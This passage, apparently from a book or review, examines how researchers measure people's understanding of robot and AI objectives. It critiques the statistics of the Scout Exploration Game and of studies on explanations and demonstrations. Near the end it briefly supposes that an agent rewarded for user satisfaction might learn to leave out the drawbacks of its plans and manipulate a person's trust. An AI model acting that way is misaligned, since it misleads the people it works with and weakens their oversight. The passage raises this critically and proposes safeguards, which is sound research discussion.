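The other half of Sanneman and Shah's suite is about behaviour. In preference elicitation, people look at several trajectories and choose the one that best fits the robot's objective. Their score is the percentage they get right. The choice of trajectories matters a great deal, because on a map like the easy one in the previous section, a person could get full marks without knowing the weights. Sanneman and Shah therefore planned to select questions by how much information the answers would provide.

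In the test called best demonstration, the person produces the behaviour she thinks is optimal under the robot's reward function. With ξ* for the truly optimal trajectory and ξ_H for hers, the score is

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

This simplifies to R(ξ_H)/R(ξ*), the share of the available reward that she obtained. In the earlier example with a northern route worth 5.6 and a southern one worth 4.2, a person who shows the southern route scores 0.75. Under preference elicitation, her answer would just be wrong. Partial credit is useful because some mistakes lose much less reward than others. However, adding 10 points to every route would raise her score to 14.2/15.6 = 0.91 without changing any decision, and if all the rewards are negative, a bad demonstration can score above 1. The measure works best when zero reward has a natural meaning, such as achieving nothing.

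Both behaviour tests also require planning, so a person who knows the weights may still draw a poor route, and someone who misjudges them may draw a good one. Sanneman and Shah add the two weight scores into one composite, the two behaviour scores into another, and all four into a total. These two people can get the same total, so the separate composites are more informative.

### Predicting the next action

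Action prediction is the measure closest to what a collaborator needs when she has to fit her work around a system's. Anderson and colleagues used it alongside free descriptions. At each of 14 decision points in a simple strategy game, an agent had to attack one of four quadrants of the map. The 124 participants, who had no AI training, predicted its target before they saw its move or any explanation of it. A correct prediction therefore had to rest on what they had learned earlier. An explanation shown first might have revealed the target.

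Scores on this measure can depend more on the situation than on the explanation. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of the people who never saw an explanation predicted correctly, which left little for explanations to improve. At some others, where the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing. An average over all 14 would combine these cases, and could have been different with another selection of situations. Better descriptions of the agent also did not always come with better predictions. People who saw both of the study's kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither, but at three decision points they were the worst of the four groups at predicting it.

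### Predicting the answer to a changed case

A researcher can control the situations more tightly by changing a case the observer has already seen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) do this with language models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. An observer then reads a description that differs in one or two features and predicts the model's answer. The observer in their study is another language model, but the method and the arithmetic would work equally well with people.

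The observer makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain, a measure that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work by Hase and colleagues:

gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Because the observer sees the model's original answer both times, the gain measures what an explanation adds to an answer alone. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09. An observer who starts at 0.95 could never gain that much, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room left for improvement:

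normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The rise from 0.70 to 0.79 then becomes 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, which means that the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, but that result is much more fragile because small changes in accuracy matter more at a high baseline. At a baseline of 0.95, a single percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.20 on the normalised scale, and that could easily be noise. The scale is also asymmetrical. It can't exceed 1, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives −1, and a fall from a higher baseline can give an even lower figure. It's best to report both accuracies next to the normalised gain.

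Researchers need to choose the changed cases as carefully as the formula. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier studies for changing only one concept at a time, which can't show whether an explanation captures how several factors combine, and for inserting random words, which produces unrealistic cases. They also warn against changes so large that the observer needs knowledge the explanation did not contain. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the observer then has to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The observer may fully understand the explanation and still not know what the model believes about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues instead draw the original and changed cases from real datasets and let them differ in at most two features.

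A normalised gain below 1 doesn't always mean the explanations are flawed. If a model gives different answers when asked the same question twice, even an observer who knows its most likely answer to every question will sometimes be wrong. For one model, Mayne and colleagues estimate the highest achievable gain at about 0.78. Because the gain is an average, it can be positive even when a minority of explanations are badly misleading.

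### Asking people how well they understand

The easiest measure to collect is a rating scale. Yuan and colleagues asked players about their trust in the scouts, in addition to having them estimate the weights, and many studies ask people whether an explanation helped them understand. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether such ratings can replace measures of performance. They also tested a second shortcut, the proxy task, in which people predict an AI's decision instead of making a decision with its help.

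Two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI assessed whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants who read explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and the other for the rest.

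In the proxy experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other experiment, 102 people made the decision about fat content themselves. Of these, 18 had no help from the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw its recommendation with an explanation.

| Measure | Predicting the AI: similar plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: similar plates | Own decision: ingredients |
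|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Chose this AI as more trustworthy | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this AI | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.48 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted and preferred the version that showed similar plates. People who made their own decisions favoured the version that listed ingredients, but they caught the AI's mistakes less often with it than with the other version. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

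Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention is responsible. The proxy task requires people to study the explanation, but a person judging a meal can accept the AI's recommendation without reading the reasons. People in the proxy experiment had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, so people making real decisions may have avoided the effort by relying on the AI. In a follow-up study, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations had apparently made them read more closely, so thinking aloud, a standard method for studying reasoning, can also change it.

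In the proxy task, people were 64% correct with both kinds of explanation, so the task missed a difference in accuracy that appeared in real decisions. The strongest evidence in the paper is therefore against ratings. People also rated their understanding slightly higher with explanations than without (3.84 against 3.67), and their decisions were more accurate (0.74 against 0.68). The difference in accuracy is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the analysis appears to treat all 2,016 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom had no explanation. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

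How far the warning applies to collaboration depends on the job. A prediction test is artificial for someone who only takes the AI's advice, but it measures something a commander needs to do when she plans around her scouts. The test probably overstates what she would take in, though, because she will be busier than a participant whose only task is to predict. Ratings can also be useful. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of people working with artificial agents, proposes a questionnaire whose scores correlated with measures of how the team worked. A questionnaire with that kind of support deserves more confidence than a single question about trust.

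### Comparing the groups

These scores mean little without a comparison group. The most common design compares people who see only proposals with people who also see explanations. This shows what explanations add for someone who already has the proposal, which is often what a designer wants to know, but it can't show the effect of proposals or explanations alone.

To measure what proposals and explanations teach separately and together, a study needs one group that sees neither message, one that sees only the proposal, one that sees only the explanation, and one that sees both. Suppose these groups score 0.40, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65, in that order, on some test. The explanation adds 0.20 for people with no proposal but only 0.10 for people who have one, because the two messages partly overlap. A researcher who compared only the proposal group with the combined group would find the 0.10 gain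 and might conclude that explanations don't teach much, although in this example they teach more than proposals do. Estimating such an overlap takes about four times as many participants as comparing two groups with the same precision. Buçinca and colleagues had every group except the one with explanations alone. Anderson and colleagues had all four groups, but they tested combinations of two kinds of explanation (maps of what the agent was attending to, and bars showing the rewards it expected) rather than combinations of proposals and explanations.

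Some decision-support experiments include a group that sees only the AI's explanation, but the explanation can reveal the recommendation. In the decision experiment, the ingredient lists showed whether the ingredients made up a certain percentage of fat, so participants could still have inferred the AI's recommendation if it had been deleted.

Comparisons between a demonstration and a statement of the objective are even harder to interpret, because a video of a robot and a list of its weights differ in length and in how much they reveal, as well as in form. The test can also favour people who have read the weights if it uses sliders, or people who have watched the robot if it asks them to choose between trajectories. Researchers can at least detect such an advantage by using both halves of Sanneman and Shah's suite.

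### Extra text, extra time and answers given away

People who receive explanations have more to read, and the extra text might help for reasons unrelated to the system's objectives, such as by describing the map or making people concentrate. Having all four groups doesn't solve this, since the group with both messages still reads the most. A better control replaces the explanation with another of the same kind. Mayne and colleagues swapped a model's explanation for one written by a different model that had given the same answer. If the model's own explanation still helps more, the advantage can't come merely from having something plausible to read. A study with people could do the same with reasons from a robot that proposed the same route but had different weights.

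Reading more also takes more time. Anderson and colleagues allowed everyone 12 minutes for the first decision point and 8 for each of the others. At every decision point, the people who saw both kinds of explanation were slower than the sum of the delays from each kind would predict. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A time limit stops people who get explanations from thinking for longer, but it can also leave them less time to think about the task itself. Without a limit, they may do better just because they spent longer on it. Researchers can at least record the times and check whether the people who took longer did better.

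The most serious confound arises when the message contains the answer to the test. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports that giving people the reward information directly was effective regardless of how many features the reward function had. This finding is useful to designers, but when a test asks for the weights, some of the success may be copying. The same concern applies to the full explanations in the scouting game, which partly disclosed the weights.

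Testing people on a new case largely removes the doubt. A player who has read the weights still has to work out what they imply to predict which of two unfamiliar routes the robot will choose. If she predicts correctly, it hardly matters that the explanation gave her the weights, because she can use them to anticipate the robot.

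## The Scout Exploration Game: proposals with and without explanations

The scouting game used in many of the earlier examples comes from an experiment that compared proposals with and without explanations. Yuan and colleagues built the game to study what they call bidirectional value alignment, in which a person and a machine work together while the machine learns what the person wants and the person learns what the machine currently believes she wants.

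Most research on explaining AI systems covers only the second task. The person studies a system that does not change. Yixin Zhu, one of the project's supervisors, calls this the "passive machine-active user" arrangement in *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023), a news item from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In the scouting game, the player's replies change what the scouts do next, so the researchers could measure whether explanations improve those replies as well as the player's understanding.

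### One round of the game

The three scouts start in the bottom right corner of the map and have to reach the top left. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout comes close. Some tiles hold gold bricks, which count as resources, and others hold suspicious devices wired together in loops. The player's screen shows what the scouts have found, along with the weights of her mission.

In each round, the player accepts or rejects three proposed routes, one from each scout, and rates her satisfaction with the proposals and any explanations. After every second round she sets the four sliders to estimate the scouts' current weights, and after every fifth she answers questions about trust and an attention check. Games lasted about 16 rounds. Only the researchers received the slider and trust answers, so accurate slider estimates did not help the scouts.

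Yuan and colleagues estimate that the scouts' planning problem has about 10¹²⁶ possible courses of play, compared with 10¹²³ for chess. A player therefore can't check a proposal by working out the alternatives. Her own part is much simpler, because she gives only three yes-or-no answers in each round, which allow eight combinations.

The researchers randomly assigned players to three groups. The proposal-only group saw each route as a line on the map, with a sentence such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory." The brief-explanation group saw the same sentence with a benefit added, as in the message quoted earlier about the top 1% for saving time. The full-explanation group saw this longer sentence and also read in a second panel, for example, that the scout wanted to "save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection".

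The wording of the explanations varied between players in the same group, because the program that writes them chooses templates based on each player's satisfaction ratings and shortens messages that would repeat what that player has already read. The experiment therefore compared three versions of a communicating system rather than three fixed texts.

### From a yes or no to new weights

The scouts plan as a team. They compare many combinations of three routes using the weighted score described earlier and choose the best one. The weights in this score are w, the scouts' current estimate of the player's weights.

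To learn from her answers, they need a model of how she gives them. Yuan and colleagues use a Boltzmann model in which she compares the team's prospects with and without the proposed route i:

P(accept i) = exp(β₁ w·f(i)) / [exp(β₁ w·f(i)) + exp(β₁ w·f(¬i))]

Here f(i) adds up the forecasts for the combinations that include route i, f(¬i) does the same for those that leave it out, and w·f is the usual weighted sum over the four goals. The scouts then shift w in the direction that would have made her actual answer more likely. For a single proposal, the step simplifies to

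w ← w + ηβ₁(m − p)[f(i) − f(¬i)]

where m is 1 if she accepted and 0 if she rejected, p is the chance of acceptance that the scouts had predicted, and η sets the size of the step. With three proposals, the scouts add up three such terms. Finally, they adjust the weights so that none is negative and all four add up to 1.

Suppose all four weights are 0.25 and a scout proposes a route that would gain the team 2 points for time but lose it 1 point for devices. With β₁ = 1 and η = 0.1 (both invented for this example), the scouts expect her to accept with probability 0.56. If she rejects the route, the weight on time falls to 0.15, the weight on devices rises to 0.32, and the other two rise to 0.26. If she accepts it, the weight on time rises to 0.33 and the weight on devices falls to 0.20. The rejection moves the weights further because the scouts expected it less.

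This first step treats an answer as a verdict on the route. Yuan and colleagues call it level-1 theory of mind, borrowing the psychologists' term for reasoning about what other people want and believe. At level 2, the scouts also treat the answer as a lesson. They assume that the player knows how the first step works and favours whichever answer would bring their weights closest to the true ones. With g(a) for the direction of the first step after answer a, and w* for the true weights, the chance that she gives answer a is

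P(a) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖w + ηg(a) − w*‖²)

where the double bars stand for distance. The scouts compare the answer they received with the others she could have sent, and this comparison adds a third term to the update:

w ← w + ηg(a) + 2β₂η²[g(a) − ḡ]

Here ḡ is the average of g over the possible answers, each counted according to its probability. Those probabilities depend on w*, which the scouts don't know, so they use the weights from the first step instead. In the example, with β₂ = 2, the extra term lowers the weight on time from 0.15 to 0.12 after a rejection and raises the weight on devices from 0.32 to 0.34.

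With only one proposal, the extra term always points the same way as the first step, so assuming that the player is teaching only makes the scouts react more strongly to each answer. This helps if she is teaching, but a player who judges the proposal on its merits can give the opposite answer. Suppose the true weight on time is 0.4 and the scouts estimate it at 0.6. A player who is judging will accept a fast route if it still suits the mission, but one who is teaching may reject it to bring the weight down. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that robots that expect teaching can go wrong when people aren't teaching. The scouting experiment can't show whether the second level helped, because all three groups played with the same learning algorithm.

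### Why the scouts propose their best plan

The scouts propose the plan that scores best under their current estimate, even when they would learn more from another. The most informative proposal tends to be the one the scouts are least sure about. Yuan and colleagues feared that such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and give the player a wrong idea of their weights.

For example, suppose the scouts give devices little weight but aren't sure this is right. They could learn a lot by proposing a long detour to inspect devices and seeing whether the player accepts it. A player who reads each proposal as a sign of the scouts' priorities would wrongly conclude that they care a great deal about devices, and might try to correct a mistake they haven't made.

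The scouts probably learn less from each answer when they propose their best plan, but they give the player an honest sign of what they believe. If players who saw only proposals failed to work out the scouts' weights, the researchers therefore can't attribute the failure to proposals designed to get information from the player.

### What the scouts learned about the players

In all three groups, the scouts' weights matched the mission better at the end of the game than at the beginning, but how closely they matched varied widely by group. Kendall's coefficient, which compares the order of the goals in two sets of weights, was about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the group with brief explanations and 0.5 in the group with full explanations. The difference between the two explanation groups was not significant.

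If no weights are tied, a coefficient of 0.2 means that the scouts had 60% of the pairs of goals in the right order. The other two coefficients correspond to 70% and 75%. Yuan and colleagues write that the scouts in every group had correctly ranked at least 60% of the goals' importance by a quarter of the way through the game. This makes the proposal-only group's result sound much better than it is, because guessing would get 50% of the pairs right.

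The scouts' scores levelled off after about a quarter of the game, roughly four rounds or a dozen yes-or-no answers. The groups' scores already differed by then (F(2,132) = 19.1, P < 0.001) and still differed at the end (F = 11.6, P < 0.001). These statistics imply that the type of message accounted for about 22% of the variation in scores after the first quarter and 15% at the end. BIGAI reports that the scouts "aligned" with the player's values as early as 25% into the game, but it would be more accurate to say that they stopped improving.

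A final score of 0.5 is hard to interpret because the article's statistics section doesn't mention ties. The researchers report only that they ranked the goals by weight and computed the coefficient between the two rankings. Four of the seven missions have one dominant goal. If the other three goals in such a mission have equal weights, only three of the six pairs have a correct order. Scouts that had learned this mission perfectly, apart from tiny differences among the minor goals, would score 0.5 if the researchers counted ties as zero and divided by six, but 0.71 under the common tau-b rule. The comparison between groups is more reliable, since the same rule presumably applied to all of them and players received their missions at random.

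### What the players learned about the scouts

The players' estimates of the scouts' weights test more directly what proposals and explanations reveal about a system's objectives. Players who saw only proposals were no better at estimating the weights at the end of the game than at the beginning (P = 0.776). Players who received explanations improved, whether the explanations were brief (P = 0.002) or full (P = 0.007).

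| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' final coefficient against the mission | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change in players' estimates, start to end | No significant change | Improved | Improved |
| Point at which players' estimates levelled off | – | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
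| Time per round (seconds, from the averages) | 81 | 82 | 120 |

From the halfway point on, the full-explanation group estimated the scouts' weights more accurately than the other two groups. The brief-explanation group was more accurate than the proposal-only group only at the end (P = 0.026). The article gives the average scores for this direction only as box plots, but the test statistics allow a rough estimate of the differences. At the end of the game, the full-explanation group scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher than the proposal-only group, and the brief-explanation group was between them, about half a standard deviation from each.

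The failure of the proposal-only players is striking because they had plenty of information. An average player saw about 46 proposals and watched the scouts move after each round. The scouts' weights also changed little after the first quarter, so players were estimating nearly constant values for most of the game. These players may still have learned something, since the data are compatible with an average change anywhere from a fall of 0.3 standard deviations to a rise of nearly 0.4. But players in the other two groups did better in the same game, so the task wasn't impossible.

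The formal models suggest why the weights were hard to infer. A person can infer them from a proposal only by knowing which alternatives the scout rejected, and the player saw one route per scout on a map that was still partly hidden. The scouts also chose their three routes together. One might inspect devices because the other two were already hurrying to the destination, so its route alone could misrepresent the team's priorities. To infer the weights, a player would have had to consider all three routes and the ones the scouts rejected in favor of them.

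The advantage of full explanations over brief ones is less certain than their advantage over no explanations. Yuan and colleagues compared the full and brief explanation groups at three points in the second half of the game and got P-values of 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031. They used a threshold of 0.05 for every test and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for comparing three groups in pairs would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and none of the three results would then be significant. The difference between brief explanations and proposals alone would not be significant either. The difference between full explanations and proposals alone would remain significant, with P below 0.001 at all three points.

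Some scores are also missing. The degrees of freedom show that the comparison of first and last estimates covers 39 of the 45 proposal-only players and 40 of the 45 full-explanation players. The statistics section gives no reason for the gaps. Ties are again one possible reason, because a player who leaves all four sliders at the same value has no score under the tau-b rule.

### Copying from the message or from the mission

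Players could have scored well on the sliders without inferring much about the scouts, for example by copying from the full explanations, which partly disclosed the weights. Copying may explain some of the gap between the full and brief groups, but it can hardly explain the brief group's improvement, because that group's messages described the route and not the weights.

Players could also have assumed that the scouts understood them and set the sliders to the weights on their own mission panel. The researchers score a player by comparing her answer with the scouts' current weights, and they score the scouts by comparing the mission's weights with those same weights. A player who copied the mission would therefore get the same score for understanding the scouts as the scouts got for understanding her. At the end of the game, she would score about 0.2 in the proposal-only group, 0.4 in the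 brief group and 0.5 in the full group. Her score would also rise during the game as the scouts learned, even if she ignored every proposal and explanation.

This weakens the evidence that players learned about the scouts from explanations. Players in the explanation groups may have scored better partly because their scouts had come to agree with them. The strategy is plausible, since people tend to assume that a partner who takes their feedback has absorbed it. It is less likely to explain why full explanations led to better scores than brief ones, because the scouts agreed with the mission about equally well in those two groups.

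A researcher could test whether players understood the scouts or projected their own priorities onto them by looking at the moments when the scouts were wrong about the player's priorities. If a player's mission puts devices first and the scouts currently put time first, a player who understands them will set the time slider highest. Yuan and colleagues deposited their data and code in Dryad, a public repository, so this check should be possible without a new experiment.

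### Why better understanding did not improve feedback

Players who received full explanations estimated the scouts' weights better than players who received brief ones, but the scouts learned no more from these players. Yuan and colleagues suspect either that the full explanations overloaded players' attention or that players' answers were too coarse, and the second seems more likely.

A player who reads that the scouts give time too much weight cannot tell them so. She can only accept or reject the three proposed routes, and she can usually decide that from her mission and the merits of each route.

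The result also suggests that players were judging the routes more than teaching the scouts. The best lesson depends on what the learner currently believes, as in the earlier example of a player who rejects a good fast route to lower a weight that is too high. If players had been teaching, those who knew the scouts' weights better should have given better lessons. The evidence is only suggestive, because teaching and judging will often lead to the same answer.

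But proposals with explanations did lead to much better feedback than proposals alone. Yuan and colleagues say this is because explanations help the player understand what the scouts currently believe, so she responds better and the scouts learn more from her response. The timing fits this account poorly. The scouts in the explanation groups were already ahead after a quarter of the game, but the article reports differences between the players' estimates only from the halfway point. Players with brief explanations didn't understand the scouts significantly better than proposal-only players until the end, long after their feedback had made a difference.

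A simpler explanation is that players learned about the routes from the messages. A player whose mission is to save time can accept a route once she reads that it is among the fastest 1%, without knowing anything about the scouts' weights. A player who sees only the proposal has to judge the route's speed from a line on a half-hidden map, and she will sometimes reject a route that suits her mission. The explanation can therefore improve a player's decision without helping her infer the scouts' weights. This would also explain why full explanations added so little to the feedback, since the brief ones already included the main benefit. The timing doesn't entirely rule out the researchers' account, because an early difference in understanding could have been too small for the tests to detect.

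Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Players rated their confidence in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts could hardly make a catastrophic mistake and always reached the destination, so players had little reason to distrust them, with or without explanations. They also suggest that a short game may not be enough to change how socially intelligent the scouts seem. The researchers would have missed the benefits they found on other measures if they had asked only about trust.

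### Time, exclusions and what the game left out

Players with full explanations spent about two minutes on each round, compared with about 80 seconds in the other two groups, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the full explanations' content from that of the extra thinking time. Players with brief explanations took almost exactly as long per round as players with none, but their scouts still learned much more. These players' better feedback must have come from the content of the explanations or from the mere presence of a reason.

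The exclusions are more worrying. After 167 students passed a test on the rules, the researchers removed 19 for failing attention checks, which left 148. They then removed everyone whose alignment scores were outliers at any stage, using the usual cutoff of 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the middle half of the scores. This excluded seven players from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group, leaving 45 in each. The degrees of freedom show that the main tests used this smaller sample of 135.

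An unusual score on the outcome under study is a poor reason to exclude someone, unlike a failed attention check. If long messages helped most players but badly confused a few, this rule could have removed the confused players and made full explanations look better than they were. The article doesn't report whether the excluded scores were high or low. The 13 exclusions probably don't matter much for the large difference between full explanations and proposals alone, but they could easily matter for the comparison between full and brief explanations, where the P-values are close to the threshold. The public data should help answer this question too.

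All the players were students from two Californian universities who took part for course credit and played in a web browser. They were probably quicker with an unfamiliar interface than many people who work with machines, but they had less at stake and no experience of the job. A professional who supervised the same robots for months might learn to interpret proposals without explanations in a way nobody could in 20 minutes.

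Players in the experiment also never had to predict a scout's behaviour, such as where it would go next or which of two new routes it would choose. A prediction test would have been harder to pass by either kind of copying.

Yuan and colleagues also leave the effect of alignment on task performance for future work. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), the doctoral thesis of one of the study's lead authors, describes a panel that showed players a running score for each goal. The overall score was the sum of these scores, weighted according to the mission. The researchers could have compared it between the groups, but the article reports only how well the two sides knew each other's weights. Scouts whose weights are closer to the mission should choose better routes, but the difference in score could be small if the remaining errors concern goals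 that rarely conflict.

Another experiment in the thesis suggests that understanding a robot helps a team only modestly. Gao showed 202 people how a robot arm moves, asked them to mark the points they thought it could reach, and then had them clear a table with it. People who judged the arm's reach more accurately earned higher team rewards, but the correlation was only 0.20. Their ratings of how easily they could tell where the arm could reach correlated even more weakly with their accuracy, at 0.11. The experiment tested people's understanding of what a robot can do, not what it values, so it only roughly indicates what the scouting scores might have shown.

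### Later work on two-way alignment

The results on scouts and players come from one experiment. A replication with new participants, a fixed set of messages and no exclusions based on the outcome would be a valuable addition. In the BIGAI news item, the researchers describe plans to extend the method to physical robots and to teams that work together on many tasks. Zilong Zheng, who co-wrote the study, has since worked on household robots that use large language models. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with four co-authors, presents a benchmark of everyday chores in which a robot must respect both a person's preferences and the physical limits of the situation.

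More recent simulations suggest a reason why good understanding and good feedback don't always go together. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that doesn't cite the scouting study, uses a version of ChefWorld, the simulated kitchen in which a robot has to work out which dish a human wants. The simulated human has to estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions, whereas in earlier models of this kind she knows them exactly. She keeps a hundred guesses about those beliefs and gives more weight to the ones that fit what the robot has just done.

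Li and colleagues then varied the simulated human's rationality coefficient, β. At β = 0.5, her actions were so erratic that her estimate of the robot's beliefs never settled. At β = 1, 5 and 10, her estimate came to match the robot's beliefs after about 260, 140 and 80 steps, respectively. She then understood the robot equally well in all three cases, but the robot was less confident of the dish she wanted at β = 10 than at β = 5. The researchers infer that a highly rational human is less inclined to choose actions that teach. To correct the robot, she has to know what it believes and also act in a way that distinguishes her dish from the others. The players with full explanations may have known what the robot believed without acting in a way that corrected it, although a simulation can't show what real players were doing.

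Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose a more ambitious kind of two-way adaptation, in which an agent would estimate a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction and choose its actions partly to change them. For example, it might slow down or explain its movements when it detects that the person's trust is falling. They have tested only a small part of this. In a pilot study, students followed instructions to steer a four-legged robot either competently or incompetently, and observers who hadn't seen the instructions rated its competence. The ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69, so a robot's behaviour does affect what people think of it, as most people would expect.

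The scouts already did a little of what this proposal describes, because they chose their sentence templates by how satisfied the player was. This was fairly harmless, since the planner supplied the content. An agent rewarded for the player's satisfaction that could also choose which reasons to give might learn to leave out the drawbacks of its plans. Tsoi and colleagues argue that an agent able to improve a person's state of mind can use the same means to manipulate her, and they suggest safeguards such as limiting how fast it may change her trust. A more direct check for explanations would be to measure how accurately the player can estimate the agent's weights, as Yuan and colleagues did, as well as how satisfied she is.

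## Experiments on showing behaviour versus stating objectives

Every player in the scouting game saw what the scouts proposed and where they went, so the game couldn't test whether people learn more about a robot's objectives by watching it or by reading a statement of them. Merker and colleagues came closer to making that comparison in a user study based on their coffee-carrying example. A real robot arm asked people for corrections with no guidance, after demonstrating what it had learned so far, or with a sentence naming the objective it was unsure about.

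### Correcting a robot arm

Twelve participants guided a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug to the edge of a table. They all knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, keep away from the laptop and keep away from people. The researchers told them that the robot was bad at the task and that they should focus only on what it didn't understand.

In the unguided condition, the robot asked only for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first carried the mug along the best path under its current weights. In the explanation condition, it said, for example, that it was uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asked for a demonstration "focusing on" that distance.

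Each participant worked under all three conditions, in an order balanced across participants. Each condition had two tasks. The robot's earlier training had neglected distance to people in one task and distance to the laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task, for a total of 216 across the study. The researchers added each set of three to the same initial demonstrations, had the robot relearn its weights, and measured how well the trajectories it then selected served the true objectives.

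| Condition | Mean change in reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Rollout | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Explanation | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The explanation condition did significantly better on reward than each of the other two (P < 0.001 for both), which did not differ from each other. Workload and preferences did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The changes in reward are small. In the paper's simulations, a reward of 1 corresponds to the range between the worst and best trajectories. If the user study used the same scale, the explanation condition's lead was about 4% of that range.

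These scores measure how well people corrected the robot, not how well they inferred its objectives. Participants who heard "distance to the laptop" were told which objective was the problem. After a rollout, participants had to work it out themselves, and many got it wrong. When the researchers asked what they had emphasised, they often named an objective that the robot already handled. One demonstration therefore often failed to reveal the faulty weight, even to people who knew all four objectives, although the robot had not chosen that demonstration for what it would reveal.

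### Where the gain came from

The robot also learned differently in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann model with a separate rationality coefficient for each objective:

P(trajectory | w) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢwᵢfᵢ(trajectory))

A high βᵢ means the demonstrator attended to objective i. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of the weight wᵢ fits the demonstration equally well, so the robot learns nothing about that weight from it. In the explanation condition, the researchers gave the new demonstrations a high β for the named objective and a low β for the rest, and did the reverse for the initial demonstrations. In the other two conditions, they treated all demonstrations alike.

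Suppose a participant concentrates on the laptop and lets the mug tilt a little. A robot that treats all demonstrations alike will infer from the tilt that keeping the mug upright matters less than it had learned. A robot that uses the weighting will learn about the laptop from her demonstration and ignore the tilt.

Merker and colleagues tested how much the weighting mattered by removing it from the explanation condition. The mean change fell from +0.021 to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting to all three conditions, the explanation condition still did best, but the differences were no longer significant (all P ≥ 0.183). The main comparison was therefore between explanations plus weighting and conditions that had neither, and most of the gain seems to have come from the weighting.

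The explanation still matters because it gives the robot a reason to use the weighting. A robot that has just asked about the laptop can reasonably assume that the next demonstration is about the laptop, an assumption that would often be wrong after a rollout. The explanation mainly helped the robot interpret what people showed it, and there is less evidence that it improved the demonstrations. On the paper's distance measure, participants kept the arm only slightly farther from people when the robot named that objective (0.418, compared with 0.412 unguided and 0.393 after a rollout). They also became less consistent about the objectives it hadn't named, which is probably why their demonstrations did harm without the weighting.

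The robot's message combined a statement of uncertainty with an instruction to focus on one objective. The instruction alone might have worked just as well, so the study can't show that people benefited from knowing why the robot was asking.

The explanations in the user study were also always correct, because the researchers told the robot which objective had been neglected. In practice, the robot would have to work this out itself. Merker and colleagues propose using how much the initial demonstrations vary, as the distance from the laptop did in the coffee example. The robot compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who do and don't pursue each objective, then asks about the objective most likely to have been neglected. In simulations, robots that used this method generally improved faster than robots that asked about randomly chosen objectives. But the simulated teachers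 always did what the robot asked, and no human participant heard a wrong explanation. If a participant had, the weighting would have made the error worse by discounting everything she showed about the objective that needed attention.

Even when the robot named the correct objective, its explanation could still be ambiguous because it didn't include what the robot had got wrong. Some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer to the laptop than they otherwise had, while others took it as a request to stay as far away as possible. In the task about people, the standard deviation of participants' distances rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation.

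### Stating the whole value function

Naming one objective is useful when a person has only one gap in their knowledge of the robot's goals, but someone new to the robot may need to learn all the weights in its reward function. Sanneman and Shah compared ways of teaching these weights in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*. They varied the reward function's complexity (its number of features) and measured people's workload and understanding.

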